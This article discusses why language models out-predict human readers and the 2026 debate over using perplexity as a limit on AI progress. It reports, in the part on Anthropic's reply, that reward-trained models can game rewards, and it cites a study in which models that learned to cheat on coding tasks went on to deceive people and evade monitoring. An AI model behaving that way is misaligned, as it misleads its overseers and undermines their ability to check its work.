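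They blame two kinds of memory. The first is memory of the training text. Many readers don't know which city comes after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", so "Tupelo" slows them down, but a large model predicts it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Models can also memorize a passage after only a few exposures.

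The second is memory of the text in front of the model. A transformer can look back over tens of thousands of words without forgetting any of them. When a passage repeats, the model's probabilities for the repeated words approach 1, while people's predictions don't become that certain. Models also have little trouble with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may be able to track several readings of a sentence at once.

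Some evidence directly supports the view that much of language models' lead over people in prediction comes from memory. Models, especially larger ones, predict proper names much better than human readers do, and models trained on less text predict people's reading times better. The evidence about names is preliminary and correlational, and training a model on less text changes more than how many facts it memorizes. Still, if much of the lead comes from memory, it doesn't come from the kind of reasoning that Gwern expected the last gains in prediction to require.

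### Why loss still tracks ability among models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between models' loss and their benchmark scores. If loss tracks ability that closely, it seems odd that a model can have a lower loss than a person but far less ability.

Both results can hold because Huang and colleagues compared models only with other models, which were broadly similar and had learned from similar text in the same way. A model that predicted better had usually been trained on more text or had more parameters, which tends to improve both its knowledge of facts and its reasoning. People have a different mixture of strengths. Suppose a reader loses 30 bits predicting the names on a page and none predicting its logic, while a model loses 10 bits on each. The model has the lower total loss, but the reader has understood the argument. Loss can therefore be a good guide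 to which of two similar models is more capable, but not to whether a model is more capable than a person.

The straight line relating loss to benchmark scores must also flatten over a wide enough range of loss, because no score can exceed 100%. The finding therefore supports using loss to compare models of the same kind over a limited range.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction scores to help decide how far AI companies should go. He wanted perplexity to serve as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that although developers use many methods, most only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data. This is the practical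 version of the claim that language modeling is AI-complete, in terms that Mahoney or Hutter might have used.

He also published OpenAI's own scores, which companies rarely do. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. The test text for these scores was internal code that the company had kept out of training, so no model could have memorized it. The scores are "log-perplexities", which, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, are just the average loss in nats per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which convert to perplexities as follows:

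| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

From the first ChatGPT model to one that resolved open mathematical problems, prediction improved only from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices per token to 2.1. This closely matches what Gwern had predicted about the last bits. But one could not infer mathematical ability from the number 0.76 alone. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness that nostalgebraist found in the scaling argument.

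In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

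The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that part of this was an artifact, because recent models train more on code and the test consists of code. Raschka, who thinks the scores show that pretraining hasn't stalled, also mentions the amount of code in training as a possible source of gains. Another worry was that after GPT-4, OpenAI had changed how its models split text into tokens, which makes losses per token harder to compare.

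Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's objection. He measured 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, using a score that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and the results on the three correlated strongly. This suggests code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general, though he couldn't run the same check on OpenAI's models.

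On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, based a policy proposal on this idea. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't give a number for it, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty for violations.

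Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers find more efficient methods, whereas a limit on loss covers those gains too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The phrase "model IQ" is harder to defend if the limits are supposed to be relative to people, because models had passed people by this measure years earlier, when they were still much less capable.

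### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Each company also tests on its own code, so one can compare how fast the models' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

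His first objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures, with ability measured by Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
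| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the less capable model.

The same table shows why loss is still useful. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI applied heavy reasoning training to its main models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, o3's slightly lower loss would account for less than one of its 22 extra points. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, but the comparison fits Huang and colleagues' result that loss distinguishes between models with similar training but does not capture the gains from different training.

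Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, as "harnessing" suggests. Even if true, this doesn't help the proposal much, because a limit is meant to restrict what models can do, and o3 could do a great deal that GPT-4o couldn't. Reasoning in writing before answering is responsible for much of what newer models can do, but OpenAI itself notes that it doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

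OpenAI's history is perhaps the clearest evidence for the objection. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have allowed most of the models OpenAI released until late 2025.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, explains that changes to training can make the loss worse without making the model any weaker. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats. If its developer lowered that probability to 0.5 and spread the rest thinly over other tokens, the loss would rise to 0.69, but the right token would still be the model's first choice. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that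 never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable. An inspector with access to the model could catch tricks this crude, but The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

The third objection is that companies that can't lower their loss any further will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. A model trained on rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and said it had evidence that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) also cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica mentions that companies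 could also get around a limit by using the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

How much progress would continue under a limit? Ivanov estimated this by fitting a simple formula to his 19 models, which developers had released between January 2025 and July 2026:

$$\text{capability} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

Capability here is the model's score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The last term, the yearly improvement among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have happened even with perplexity held fixed.

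Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if his result applies to the leading companies, though he isn't sure that it does. His data come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. If Kaplan is right about incentives, a limit would push more money and talent into other sources of progress, and progress would slow by less than Ivanov's figure implies.

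These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, the limits that Pachocki proposed at OpenAI would rest on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan wanted those other measurements to include the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. His measures relate more directly to the dangers that both companies worry about, but they need tests that people must design and keep replacing as models improve. One of the main attractions of perplexity was that it avoided this work.
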